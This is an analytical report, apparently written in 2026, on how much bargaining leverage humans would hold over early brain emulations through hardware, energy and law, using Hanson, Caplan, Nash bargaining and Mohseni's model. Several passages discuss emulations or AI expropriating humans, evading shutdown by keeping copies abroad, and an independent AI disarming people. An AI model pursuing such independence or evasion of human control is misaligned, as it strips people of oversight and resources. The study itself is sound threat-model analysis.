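# Human leverage over brain emulations that still depend on human hardware, energy and territory

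## What would humans control when the first brain emulations start work?

A brain emulation is software that models a particular person's scanned brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human. If somebody did, the emulation could hold a job, sign a contract and remember its childhood. It would run on computers that biological humans had built and were paying to cool. Writers often call an emulation an "em", or an "upload" in older work.

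That dependence would give humans some bargaining power. For a while, emulations would do economically important work but still need human labor, industry or law to keep running. In this report, "the early emulation era" means that period. How much could humans ask for during it, and how fast would their position weaken? Every answer is conditional because the technology does not exist, but the conditions can be stated.

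### From a brain to a program

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described how to make a brain emulation in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Neuroscientists would learn to model small units of the brain, perhaps single synapses or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. Someone would then take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run a model of them all on a computer. Nobody would need to understand how the brain as a whole works. Hanson compared this to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program.

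*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three stages. Researchers record the living brain's activity, map its wiring after death by cutting it into slices often just tens of nanometers thick, and then fit a computer model to both sets of data. The slicing destroys the brain, so the first emulations would probably have no living original.

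The same survey uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behavior, and calls a model that matches only the outward behavior a "simulation". A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up. An emulation would recall the event or report that it has no such memory. The difference matters for bargaining because an emulation would have the original person's loyalties, fears and grudges, and people who knew the original could guess how it would react, but nobody can assume either about an AI system.

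Researchers are still far from mapping a whole human brain. They have complete wiring diagrams for a roundworm with 302 neurons and for the brain of the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons. Mapping every synapse at that scale is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which describes a recent review of the field.

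Headlines can overstate progress toward brain emulation. In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The brain-emulation group Carboncopies objected that viral claims of this kind bypass scientific rigor, and the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly a work in progress. In November, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. The plan, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), is to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. This imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so even a complete success would not copy any one person.

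### Copying, pausing and speed

An emulation would think like a person but would differ from one in three ways that shape everything about its position.

Anyone with an emulation's file and some blank hardware could copy it. The copy would start with the same memories and skills, and the two would diverge from then on. Copies would need no childhood or training, so the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories made hardware and investors paid for it. Humans would run those factories at first.

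An operator could also save an emulation's state, stop it, and start it again later. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of their own time. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* describes how an employer might use this. A hospital lets an emulated surgeon sleep well for one night and saves the result. Whenever the surgeon tires, the hospital deletes that copy and loads the rested one. Whoever runs the machines can stop an emulation mid-sentence, which no employer can do to a biological worker. But archiving also weakens the threat of cutting the power. A power cut that would kill a hospital patient would make an archived emulation lose only some memories and some time, provided that the archive survives and somebody later turns the power back on.

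The third property is speed. An emulation's speed-up is the number of subjective years it lives in one calendar year. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and he takes a thousand times human speed as typical. At that speed, an emulation lives through almost three years in a calendar day, and a three-month negotiation with human diplomats lasts 250 years for it. The first emulations might be far slower. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, estimates that a single emulation at ordinary human speed would need tens of thousands of today's AI chips.

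An emulation that runs more slowly costs proportionally less to run. In an example from Alexander, a year at human speed costs $100 in rented hardware, and an emulation has saved $10. At a thousandth of human speed, it needs only ten cents a year, which it can cover forever by putting its savings in a bond paying 1%. It would then live slowly on its investment income in a world of much faster workers, which is roughly where Hanson expects biological humans to end up.

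### Hanson's scenario

The core of the scenario is an argument about wages, most of which was already in the 1994 essay. Imagine a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and has no strong feelings about whether there should be more of her. If an investor offers to pay for a copy, she may well agree as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each later copy, and each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes their pay down. Only a few emulations need to think this way, so long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The wage then falls to nearly the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of the one who accepts the least.

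A firm with a thousand openings for programmers would look for one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware and utilities, once emulators have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs and found a thousand useful small adjustments to their minds. An emulation could live on that wage in whatever virtual surroundings it likes. A biological worker who needs food and a house may not be able to, and Hanson expects humans to earn no wages at all.

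Emulations would crowd into a few dense, hot cities, partly because signals take time to travel. An emulation thinking a thousand times faster than a human would have a reaction time of about a ten-thousandth of a second instead of a tenth. Light covers about 30 kilometers in that time, so allowing for the round trip, two such emulations could talk comfortably only if they were within about 15 kilometers of each other. Packing that much hardware together produces a lot of heat, and in Hanson's scenario cooling pipes fill roughly half the volume of the cities.

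The whole era lasts a year or two in calendar time, during which the economy doubles every few weeks, a rate some economists find absurd. A typical emulation experiences the era as longer than the history of most countries.

Humans live comfortably at the margins on what they own. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but their total wealth rises fast because the economy becomes vastly larger. In 1994 Hanson cautioned that emulations would destroy much of the value of most people's main asset, their ability to work. People would come out ahead only if they also owned other assets, such as shares in firms that lend to emulations, and if a large enough part of the emulations' wages went to repaying those loans. Hanson suggested that people might sell fractions of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds. Failing that, he preferred that governments tax emulations and compensate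 the losers rather than ban copying.

Talking about what "humans" would own is a simplification. Some people would own data centers, but many would own nothing that rose in value and would not automatically benefit from a bargain made on behalf of humanity.

The scenario also depends on Hanson's assumption that emulations would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human abilities, which is why emulation labor would be in such demand. That order of events now looks doubtful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, with a scan of a human brain very unlikely by then. If that is right, the first emulations would compete with AI workers as well as human ones, and might earn less and matter less to the economy than Hanson supposed.

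It also explains why much of the relevant recent evidence comes from research on AI. Because of AI, researchers now study how many chips exist, who owns them, how much power they draw and whether machines could maintain themselves without people. Some of this evidence applies easily to emulations, since a data center needs electricity and cooling whatever it is running. Evidence about how AI systems behave under threat applies much less well to software with human motives.

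### Owning things and having leverage

At first, humans would control nearly everything an emulation needs. They would have the chips, the factories that make them and the data centers that house them, along with the power plants and cooling systems. In Hanson's scenario, an emulation costs about as much in energy and cooling as in hardware rent. Humans would also control the land and the legal system, including any law on whether an emulation may own property, borrow money or copy itself. Finally, they would hold financial claims such as shares, bonds and the debts that new copies take on to pay for their hardware.

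Some of these holdings are much more useful than others when the two sides are in conflict. Leverage is the ability to make the other side worse off, by withholding something or by causing harm, and a person can own a great deal without having any. Consider a retired teacher with shares in a company that rents hardware to emulations, and a technician at the substation that supplies the company's data center. If the company cheats the teacher, she can sue, but her shares are worthless if judges, police and banks stop taking her side. The technician may own nothing, but can turn off the power without a court's help. The technician loses this leverage if the data center gets a second supply or somebody takes away the keys.

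Most human wealth in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* is like a share certificate, in that it has value only while others honor the claim. This is the scenario's weak point, and Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan criticized it soon after the book came out.

Hanson hopes that humans will become something like today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill even though retirees produce little. This depends on emulations using the same courts, banks and governments as humans. Caplan, writing on Econlib in June 2016, thought this would hold if emulations were docile and robot-like, and he expected their makers to choose such people to copy. Humans would then stay in charge much as shareholders do. In a later post, *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, he compared them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars. But Hanson insists that emulations would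 be about as human as the rest of us. Caplan argued that such emulations would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met, because they would vastly outnumber a class of owners who held most of the wealth and contributed nothing.

Speed increases the risk to humans because more generations of emulations pass in each calendar year. Caplan supposed that each generation has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and calculated a risk of around 40% per calendar year, which requires about a hundred generations in that year (1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39). At Hanson's typical speed, there would be forty generations of 25 years each, and the risk would still be about 18%. The calculation treats each generation's risk as independent, and the 0.5% is an assumption, which Caplan thought would rise as emulations grew apart from humans. In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson did not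 challenge the arithmetic, but said that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could give few guarantees.

Both assume that humans already live entirely off their investments. But in the early emulation era, some humans would still run the substations and chip factories, and they could refuse to work.

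## How much hardware would emulations need, and who would be running it?

A technician at a substation can threaten an emulation only if the emulation needs that substation. An emulation that needs a warehouse full of hardware has few other places to run, while one that fits in a suitcase could run off a solar panel. The most detailed public estimate of the hardware comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo by Damon Binder, an analyst at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder developed the argument himself, but the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

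### From synapses to chips

A brain simulation usually divides time into steps of a tenth of a millisecond. At each step, the program calculates how each neuron's voltage has changed and what signal each synapse is passing on. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing requirements for two versions of the human brain. In the simple version, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. In the more detailed version, each neuron has five linked compartments with their own ion channels, and use briefly strengthens or weakens each synapse. Binder starts from the detailed version.

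A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. Simulating each one takes about eight arithmetic operations per step, at 10,000 steps a second, so the synapses need about 1.36 × 10^19 operations a second. The 86 billion neurons add only 3 × 10^17, so synapses account for 98% of the total of about 1.4 × 10^19.

Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick for AI hardware, can do around 10^15 operations a second, but only in circuits built for the large, dense matrix multiplications that AI models consist of. Brain simulation is too irregular to use those circuits, because each neuron sends signals to a few thousand scattered others. The chip's other circuits can do 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second, so one emulation would need about 209,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues judged a human-scale model to be within reach of xAI's Colossus cluster, which has 100,000 H100s. By Binder's estimate, those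 chips would supply only about half the required operations.

Moving the data is even harder than doing the arithmetic. The chips would have to read about 16 bytes per synapse 10,000 times a second, so they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Binder estimates that this kind of simulation would need 400,000 to a million chips.

Nearly all of that computation is wasted, though. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of synapse updates happen when there is no spike to process. A more efficient program updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how its state has decayed since the last update. That takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 a second for constant updating. The neurons still need updating at every step, which limits the overall reduction to about 44-fold in theory. Binder allows for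 a 10- to 50-fold reduction, since firing rates are uncertain and nobody has measured the overhead of sending spikes between tens of thousands of chips.

Memory then becomes the limit. The state of every synapse has to sit in fast memory whether or not a spike is coming, and Binder puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them. Binder's range is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the central figure. The lower numbers rely on deleting the weakest synapses to save space, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly afterward, so even the central figure is a little optimistic. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), also arrives at 20,000 chips, but for the simplest kind of neuron, and expects even that simulation to run slowly.

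The calculation could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates run from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. Even the detailed version above leaves out the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust whole regions.

It also leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so the emulation could not form new memories, and nobody could bargain with it because it would forget the deal. Binder's chip count includes an allowance for learning, which roughly doubles the memory per synapse, but neuroscientists do not yet know the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Binder suspects that getting those rules slightly wrong would be like putting the person on a drug for years, leaving them recognizable but with altered moods,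 habits and ways of learning.

### Why speed has a ceiling

To run at several times human speed, the machines have to finish each step several times faster. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for exchanging spikes. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the chips to finish the arithmetic. Adding chips would allow somewhat higher speeds at extra cost, but at a hundred times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, about the time a single message takes to cross the network and back.

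Binder expects early emulations to run at up to about five times human speed. Even this is far beyond anything researchers have achieved. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120th of real-time speed. According to Schons, the team guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, while real neurons have five to ten times as many.

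Purpose-built hardware might do better. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Hala Point, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories that computes only when spikes occur and holds about 128 billion synapses. Matching the number of synapses in a human brain would take about 1,300 of these machines. Detailed neuron models are also hard to adapt to them.

If emulations could run at most five times as fast as humans, humans would have time to notice that relations with them were getting worse. A three-month negotiation would last 15 months for an emulation, instead of the 250 years it would last at the typical speed in Hanson's scenario. Emulations would also go through generations much more slowly, so on Caplan's assumption about the risk from each generation, the chance of expropriation would fall from about 18% a year at Hanson's typical speed to about 0.1%.

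Running slowly would also save less than Hanson supposed. Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, so one running at a thousandth of human speed would still occupy all 20,000 chips while it was loaded. It could save money only by taking turns on the chips with other emulations, and it would then spend most of its time in storage, dependent on somebody to load it again.

### What one emulation would cost

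At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Binder compares this with a senior professional who earns $200 an hour. An emulation at human speed would cost 200 times as much for the same work, and 40 times as much at five times human speed. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Nobody would pay for emulations just to get contracts drafted, so an owner would need some reason to want that particular person, or at least a human mind.

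If each H100-equivalent draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, one emulation draws about 26 megawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts San Diego's average demand at about 800 megawatts, so thirty emulations would use about as much electricity as the city. The same ranking lists the Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee at about 946 megawatts, enough for 36 emulations. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had the most power of any tracked site in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts, enough for about 40.

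The assumed 1.3 kilowatts may be too high for newer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Worldwide figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* work out at about 0.7 kilowatts. At that rate an emulation would draw about 13 megawatts. Counting chips instead of watts also suggests that the assumed figure may be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, enough for 70 emulations.

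Binder uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if every AI system shut down to make room. The latest count in Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) is 20.2 million as of March 31, 2026, enough for about 1,000. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate from March, it would reach about 40 million by the end of December, so the forecast looks reasonable.

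All these counts use H100-equivalents, which measure how fast a chip computes, but an emulation needs memory, and newer chips do not gain speed and memory at the same rate. The true number of emulations could therefore be a few times higher or lower, though still tiny beside eight billion humans. With 1% of the chips, a share Binder considers generous, there would be about 20 emulations.

### Few and visible, or many and hidden

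Cutting off emulations of this kind would be fairly simple. Each needs a building full of specialized chips and a grid connection that a utility has to approve. Epoch AI already finds sites like these from satellite images and building permits, and its database covers 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity (*AI data centers*). Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI found that five companies held 71% of the capacity at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to know where every emulation was running could start by contacting those few companies.

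An emulation could not easily move to other hardware either. Sending 3.5 petabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes more than three days, and the emulation would need another 20,000 chips at the far end. Storage is cheap, though. At the $20 per terabyte per month that Binder uses for cloud storage, keeping a copy costs $70,000 a month, less than the cost of running the emulation for two hours. Its friends could keep copies in a dozen countries, so the owner of a data center could not credibly threaten to destroy it. The owner could still threaten to keep it paused until someone else offered it the hardware.

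Hanson started from very different numbers in 1994. He assumed computers with moving parts on the scale of molecules, which nobody has built, and imagined a human-shaped body 7 millimeters tall with the computer inside its head.

| | Hanson, 1994 | Binder, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second, at human speed | 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^19, or about 6 × 10^17 after all savings |
| Fast memory | 125 terabytes | about 3.5 petabytes, or 2 after deleting weak synapses |
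| Speed-up | about 260 | up to about 5 |
| Power | 16 watts | about 26 megawatts, at 1.3 kilowatts per chip |

Hanson's version uses nearly a hundred million times less energy per second of emulated experience. A factor of about 600 comes from the smaller number of operations, and the rest comes from the imagined hardware.

Hanson thought billions of such people could live and work in a single high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. A billion of them would need 16 gigawatts, about 15 times as much as New Carlisle. But a single one would need no more power than a light bulb. It could run for a while on a battery in somebody's attic, and no utility would notice it on a meter. To cut off such emulations, humans would have to search homes or shut down the grid for everyone.

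Human leverage therefore depends on how quickly emulations move from Binder's column to Hanson's. Better hardware would take them part of the way, but more slowly than general progress in computing suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, with today's El Capitan. Processing power rose about 42,400-fold, but memory only 540-fold. If fast memory became 540 times cheaper over the next twenty years, an hour of emulation would cost about $75 instead of $40,000. This is a rough guide, since bigger machines do not always mean cheaper memory. Emulations that arrived in the late 2040s might cost less than a human professional from the start, and there might never be a period in which they were few and easy to find.

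Software could close the gap much more suddenly. AI developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, which they call distillation, and someone could try the same with an emulation. Binder cites an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second, the figure Hanson also used, may be enough to do the brain's work. A distilled emulation would be an ordinary neural network, so it could use the matrix circuits that a brain simulation cannot. If its memory also fit, it might run on a single H100 for $2 an hour. Forty million chips would then run up to 40 million emulations instead of 2,000.

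It is far from clear that the copy would still be the same person. Binder thinks someone could probably distill the next few seconds of a person's behavior at a tolerable cost. Capturing how the person's beliefs and memories develop over years might require running the full emulation for years to produce training data. One subjective year at five times human speed would take 73 days and cost about $70 million, which a determined company could afford. The price is much less uncertain than whether the method works at all. If it does work, an agreement that relied on emulations staying expensive could fail within months.

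### If AI arrives first

The machines would also need operators, and whether those would be people depends on whether emulation arrives before or after AI that can do most human work.

Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation project, expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls this optimistic, makes it conditional on success with a much smaller brain, such as a fish larva's, and gives an error of 20 to 50 years. The forecast is for a generic human brain built from many people's data. An emulation of a particular person, with that person's memories and loyalties, would come later. Other forecasts are no earlier. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expects it to take a few decades. Sandberg, who built a *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), has a median date of 2064, according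 to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, which adds that researchers tend to expect AI to arrive before emulation.

AI might bring those dates forward a great deal. Binder estimates that emulation would realistically take over a year if human-level AI appeared tomorrow and quickly improved, or roughly six months if everything worked the first time. AI could trace the neurons in the scans and design the experiments, but it would still have to wait for living tissue to mature. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to do so, and the work would need at least two batches. Scanning and testing a mouse brain would then take another two to four months, and the human scan would take about as long again. Finishing the human scan within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, or robots in their place.

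Schons is more skeptical about AI's help. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, and much of the skill comes from years of practice in the lab. Scientists might also discover that they need hundreds of chemical measurements per neuron instead of a few. Schons and Binder could both be right, because Schons is thinking of AI that speeds up today's research, while Binder imagines a far more capable AI with billions of dollars to spend.

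The length of the gap between human-level AI and emulation matters at least as much as which comes first. If emulation follows by a year or two, robots would probably not have replaced everyone at power stations and chip factories, and hardware would still cost about what it does now. Humans would keep some of their leverage over a small number of conspicuous emulations. If the gap is twenty years, emulations would be cheap, and AI might have been running the substations since before the first brain was scanned. In that case, there might be no human technicians left to go on strike.

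Somebody might still direct the AI. If the technician's job at the substation went to an AI system that obeys the data center's owner, that company could switch off an emulation in seconds without having to persuade a single worker. This is more leverage than any technician has today, but it would belong to the company's managers, or to a government that can give them orders. The technician would have lost her leverage, and the retired teacher with shares in the company would have gained none that she could use in a conflict. Humanity as a whole would have no more say over the emulations than over the AI.

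If the AI took orders from nobody, the managers would lose their leverage too. Emulations and biological humans would then both be slow and expensive compared with AI, and both would depend on machines that neither ran. They might have more reason to bargain together than against each other.

Competition from AI would keep demand for emulations weak in any of these worlds. Humans could refuse to run a few dozen of them at almost no cost to the economy. But emulations that produce little have little to offer in return, and a bargain with them would not protect humans from losing wages to AI.

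### If AI development stops and emulation arrives first

Hanson's 1994 essay put emulation first because designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest engineering problems there is. In that case, computers powerful enough to run a brain could exist for decades before anyone learned to copy one. AI has since advanced so far that this now seems unlikely. More plausibly, emulation could come first because governments decide that further AI development is too dangerous and agree to stop it, but let brain research continue.

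Binder considers this the best case for investing in emulation, but still a weak one. He gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if they are, a 10% chance that world politics would allow a halt, so the chance of both is 1%. He makes clear that these are guesses. The halt would also have to last until emulation was developed. If development took a year, a halt with a constant monthly chance of collapse and an expected length of twelve months would last long enough only about 37% of the time (1/e).

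Some people want to develop emulation fast enough to beat AI without halting AI development. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that includes Sandberg, discusses one such plan. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects that partial progress in copying brains would help AI developers long before anyone finished an emulation. By Binder's own estimate, an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AI forward by about a day. If so, the objection is weak for small budgets, but the plan is weak too, because the same money would bring emulation forward by only about a week once human-level AI existed.

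If a halt did hold, humans would have far more bargaining power. People would still operate much of the power grid and the chip industry, with help from today's AI. Emulations would be the only new source of skilled minds allowed under the agreement, so companies and governments would want them badly once they became affordable. Any government enforcing the halt would already be watching large clusters of chips. A building that runs one emulation looks much like a building that trains an AI model, so inspectors would have to know about both.

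The terms of the halt would then determine how long this lasted. If governments restricted the production of advanced chips as well as the training of AI models, hardware would stay expensive, and there would be few emulations even after scientists learned to make them. If governments restricted only training, chips could keep improving, and the first emulations would be cheaper with each year of delay. After twenty years of a treaty that had kept people at work in the power stations, emulations could cost less than those people and run on hardware that thousands of firms could afford.

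## How does being needed turn into bargaining power?

A technician whose job is protected by a treaty still has work she can withhold from emulations. What she and other humans could get in return for their work depends on what each side would have if they stopped working together.

Suppose humans and emulations together produce goods worth 100 a year. If they stopped cooperating, emulations could produce 30 by themselves and humans 10. Economists call this pair of fallbacks the disagreement point. Neither side would accept less than its own fallback, so the two are bargaining over the remaining 60. If they split it equally, humans get 10 + 30 = 40 and emulations get 30 + 30 = 60.

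Now suppose emulations build enough robots to produce 85 alone. Humans do the same work as before and the total is still 100, but cooperation adds only 5, so humans get 12.5.

Humans could recover some of the loss by making a breakdown worse for emulations. Perhaps they could wreck enough power lines to cut the emulations' fallback from 85 to 60, although the fighting would also wipe out the 10 that humans could have produced. Cooperation would then add 40, and humans would get half of that, or 20. If emulations believed the threat, humans would not have to carry it out.

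| | Emulations alone | Humans alone | Gain from cooperation | Emulations get | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| After the robots | 85 | 10 | 5 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| After the robots, with a threat | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

Under an equal split, a threat helps humans only if carrying it out would hurt emulations more than humans. Here emulations would lose 25 and humans 10, so humans gain half the difference, 7.5. Humans would gain nothing by threatening to shut down a grid that both sides relied on equally.

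Whether 20 is a good result for humans depends on what they had before. Say that they had 25 a year before emulations existed. This baseline is higher than their fallback of 10 because emulations have since taken over much of the land, energy and industry that humans once used. An agreement that gives humans 20 is better for both sides than a fight, but it still leaves humans worse off than if nobody had invented emulation.

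### Where the equal split comes from

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the equal split from four conditions on any deal between two equally skilled bargainers. No other deal should be preferred by both. If the two are in identical positions, they should come out equal. Ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway should not change the outcome, and neither should changing the units that measure each side's satisfaction. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. In the first example, gains of 30 and 30 have a product of 900, while gains of 20 and 40 have a product of 800.

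The economist Eric Rasmusen offers the simpler intuition that whoever has the bigger share loses more if bargaining breaks down, and so has less reason to be tough.

The gains are equal only if both sides value each extra unit as much as the last. Suppose instead that humans are anxious about ending up with nothing, so their satisfaction grows with the square root of their gain. The product is then largest when they take 20 of the 60, and they end up with 30 instead of 40. Emulations might be less anxious. Hanson expected copying to favor people who regard losing a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, and threatening to cut the power would do little to scare such negotiators.

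Nash's 1950 theory covers only cases where neither side can harm the other without its consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash added threats. Each side first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and those commitments determine the fallbacks. Commitment matters because humans would have to destroy their own last 10 units of output to hurt emulations, and once the talks had failed they might prefer not to. If emulations expect humans to back down, the threat gains humans nothing. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), Busch and Wen studied bargainers who can affect each other's income while they disagree but have made no binding threats, and showed that such a negotiation can have many possible outcomes. The 20 that humans get in the table therefore assumes a threat that emulations fully believe.

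Bargainers need not be equally strong. In the general version of Nash's rule, the parties maximize

(humans' gain)^(1−p) × (emulations' gain)^p,

where p is the emulations' bargaining power, between 0 and 1. When the gain is money, emulations simply take the fraction p of it. With p at 0.8 in the first example, humans get 10 + 12 = 22. That is below their baseline of 25, even though emulations would lose more than half their income without them.

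The kind of fallback a side has also matters. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) distinguish what a party lives on during a dispute, such as a worker's income during a strike, from what it could get by walking away for good. Backup generators strengthen emulations' position at once because they improve what emulations live on during a dispute. An invitation to move to another country strengthens it only if the offer is better than the deal emulations would get anyway. Suppose emulations have 30 a year during the dispute and could get 50 abroad. Humans can ignore the invitation, because the deal on the table already gives emulations 60. If the foreign offer rises to 85, humans have to match it, and they keep the remaining 15.

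### How much independence is too much

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this reasoning into a general model of humans and AI. The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, and four quantities determine whether humans come out at least as well off as before AI existed:

- the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full output that it could produce with no human cooperation (0.3 and then 0.85 in the example above)
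- the share of resources that humans need to match their baseline
- the cost that humans could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output
- how much the AI cares about humans.

Humans had all the resources before AI, but they could be just as well off with a smaller share afterward, because AI would help them get more out of each acre and kilowatt-hour. In Mohseni's formula, human well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is humans' share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, both were 1. If s rises to 5, humans are as well off as before with a share of 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

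An AI that cares nothing for humans gives up resources only to get their cooperation. If it can produce 80% of its full output alone, it will give up at most the 20% that cooperation adds. So if humans need 20% of the resources, exchange alone can protect them only while the AI can produce less than 80% of its full output without them. If it can produce 90% alone, humans could get at most 10% of the resources, which would give them about 62% of their former well-being.

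This limit does not depend on how powerful the AI is, because if an AI becomes a thousand times more productive, its gains from cooperation and its fallback both grow a thousandfold.

Mohseni argues that comparative advantage, which some economists hope will protect people, only keeps independence below 1. It can pay to hire a human even when a machine is better at everything, but if human work adds 5% to output and humans need 20%, they have jobs and are still worse off than before. Competition among AI systems for human partners would help more. It could push the humans' share up to the limit, but the limit would still shrink as independence grew. Humans would also have to avoid undercutting one another, or the price of their cooperation would fall to what each of them could get without a deal.

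The ability to impose costs can replace some of the lost dependence. The two kinds of leverage add up, and together they must exceed the share that humans need:

(1 − independence) + cost humans can impose > share humans need.

With a needed share of 0.2 and independence at 0.9, humans must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's full output, and at full independence more than a fifth. Reaching these thresholds becomes harder as the economy grows. Sabotage that destroys 30 units removes 30% of output when the AI produces 100 units, but only 3% when it produces 1,000. A fully independent AI that pays humans only because they can hurt it would also be better off without them, which gives it a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

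These limits are the most that humans could get. If the AI has strong bargaining power, they may get much less, even while it still needs them. Suppose that human workers and institutions can keep functioning on 5% of resources, and that a breakdown would leave humans with 20% of their former well-being. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer humans 5% of resources. With s at 5, that would give them about 35% of their former well-being, so they would accept it rather than face a breakdown.

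Mohseni also traces a path along which the AI becomes more capable, more independent and stronger at bargaining, while a breakdown becomes more costly for humans. Humans need a third of the resources on this path, so exchange could in principle protect them until the AI's independence reached about 0.67, but they fall below their baseline at about 0.34. At that point the AI would still lose around two-thirds of its output without them, and its bargaining power has risen only to about 0.59. Mohseni chose these numbers for illustration, but the pattern also appears in a wider search of about 16,000 combinations. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but the predicted deal benefited both in only 37%.

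Humans might avoid being pushed below their baseline if the other side wanted nothing they had, because a breakdown in bargaining would then leave them no worse off. Mohseni replies that an AI could do harm without attacking anyone, by outbidding humans for land, energy and materials. Emulations in Hanson's scenario would crowd into a few dense cities, so they might leave most farmland alone, but they would still need enormous amounts of electricity.

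Emulations would become independent of humans faster in some kinds of work than in others. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers keep their bargaining power when machines complement them and lose it when machines replace them. One source of that power is that much of what workers know is in their heads, where no employer can own it. An emulation would copy that knowledge, so if a single experienced chip engineer agreed to a scan, her colleagues could no longer count on being irreplaceable. But emulations would still need people or robots to do physical work.

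### Would emulations go easy on people they love?

The AI in these calculations cares only about its own output, whereas emulations would start with old friends, living children and other loyalties formed over a lifetime.

In Mohseni's model, an AI with a degree of care α gives human well-being the weight α and its own goals the weight 1 − α. If it is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, humans stay above their baseline only if α is greater than

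κ / (κ + s/e),

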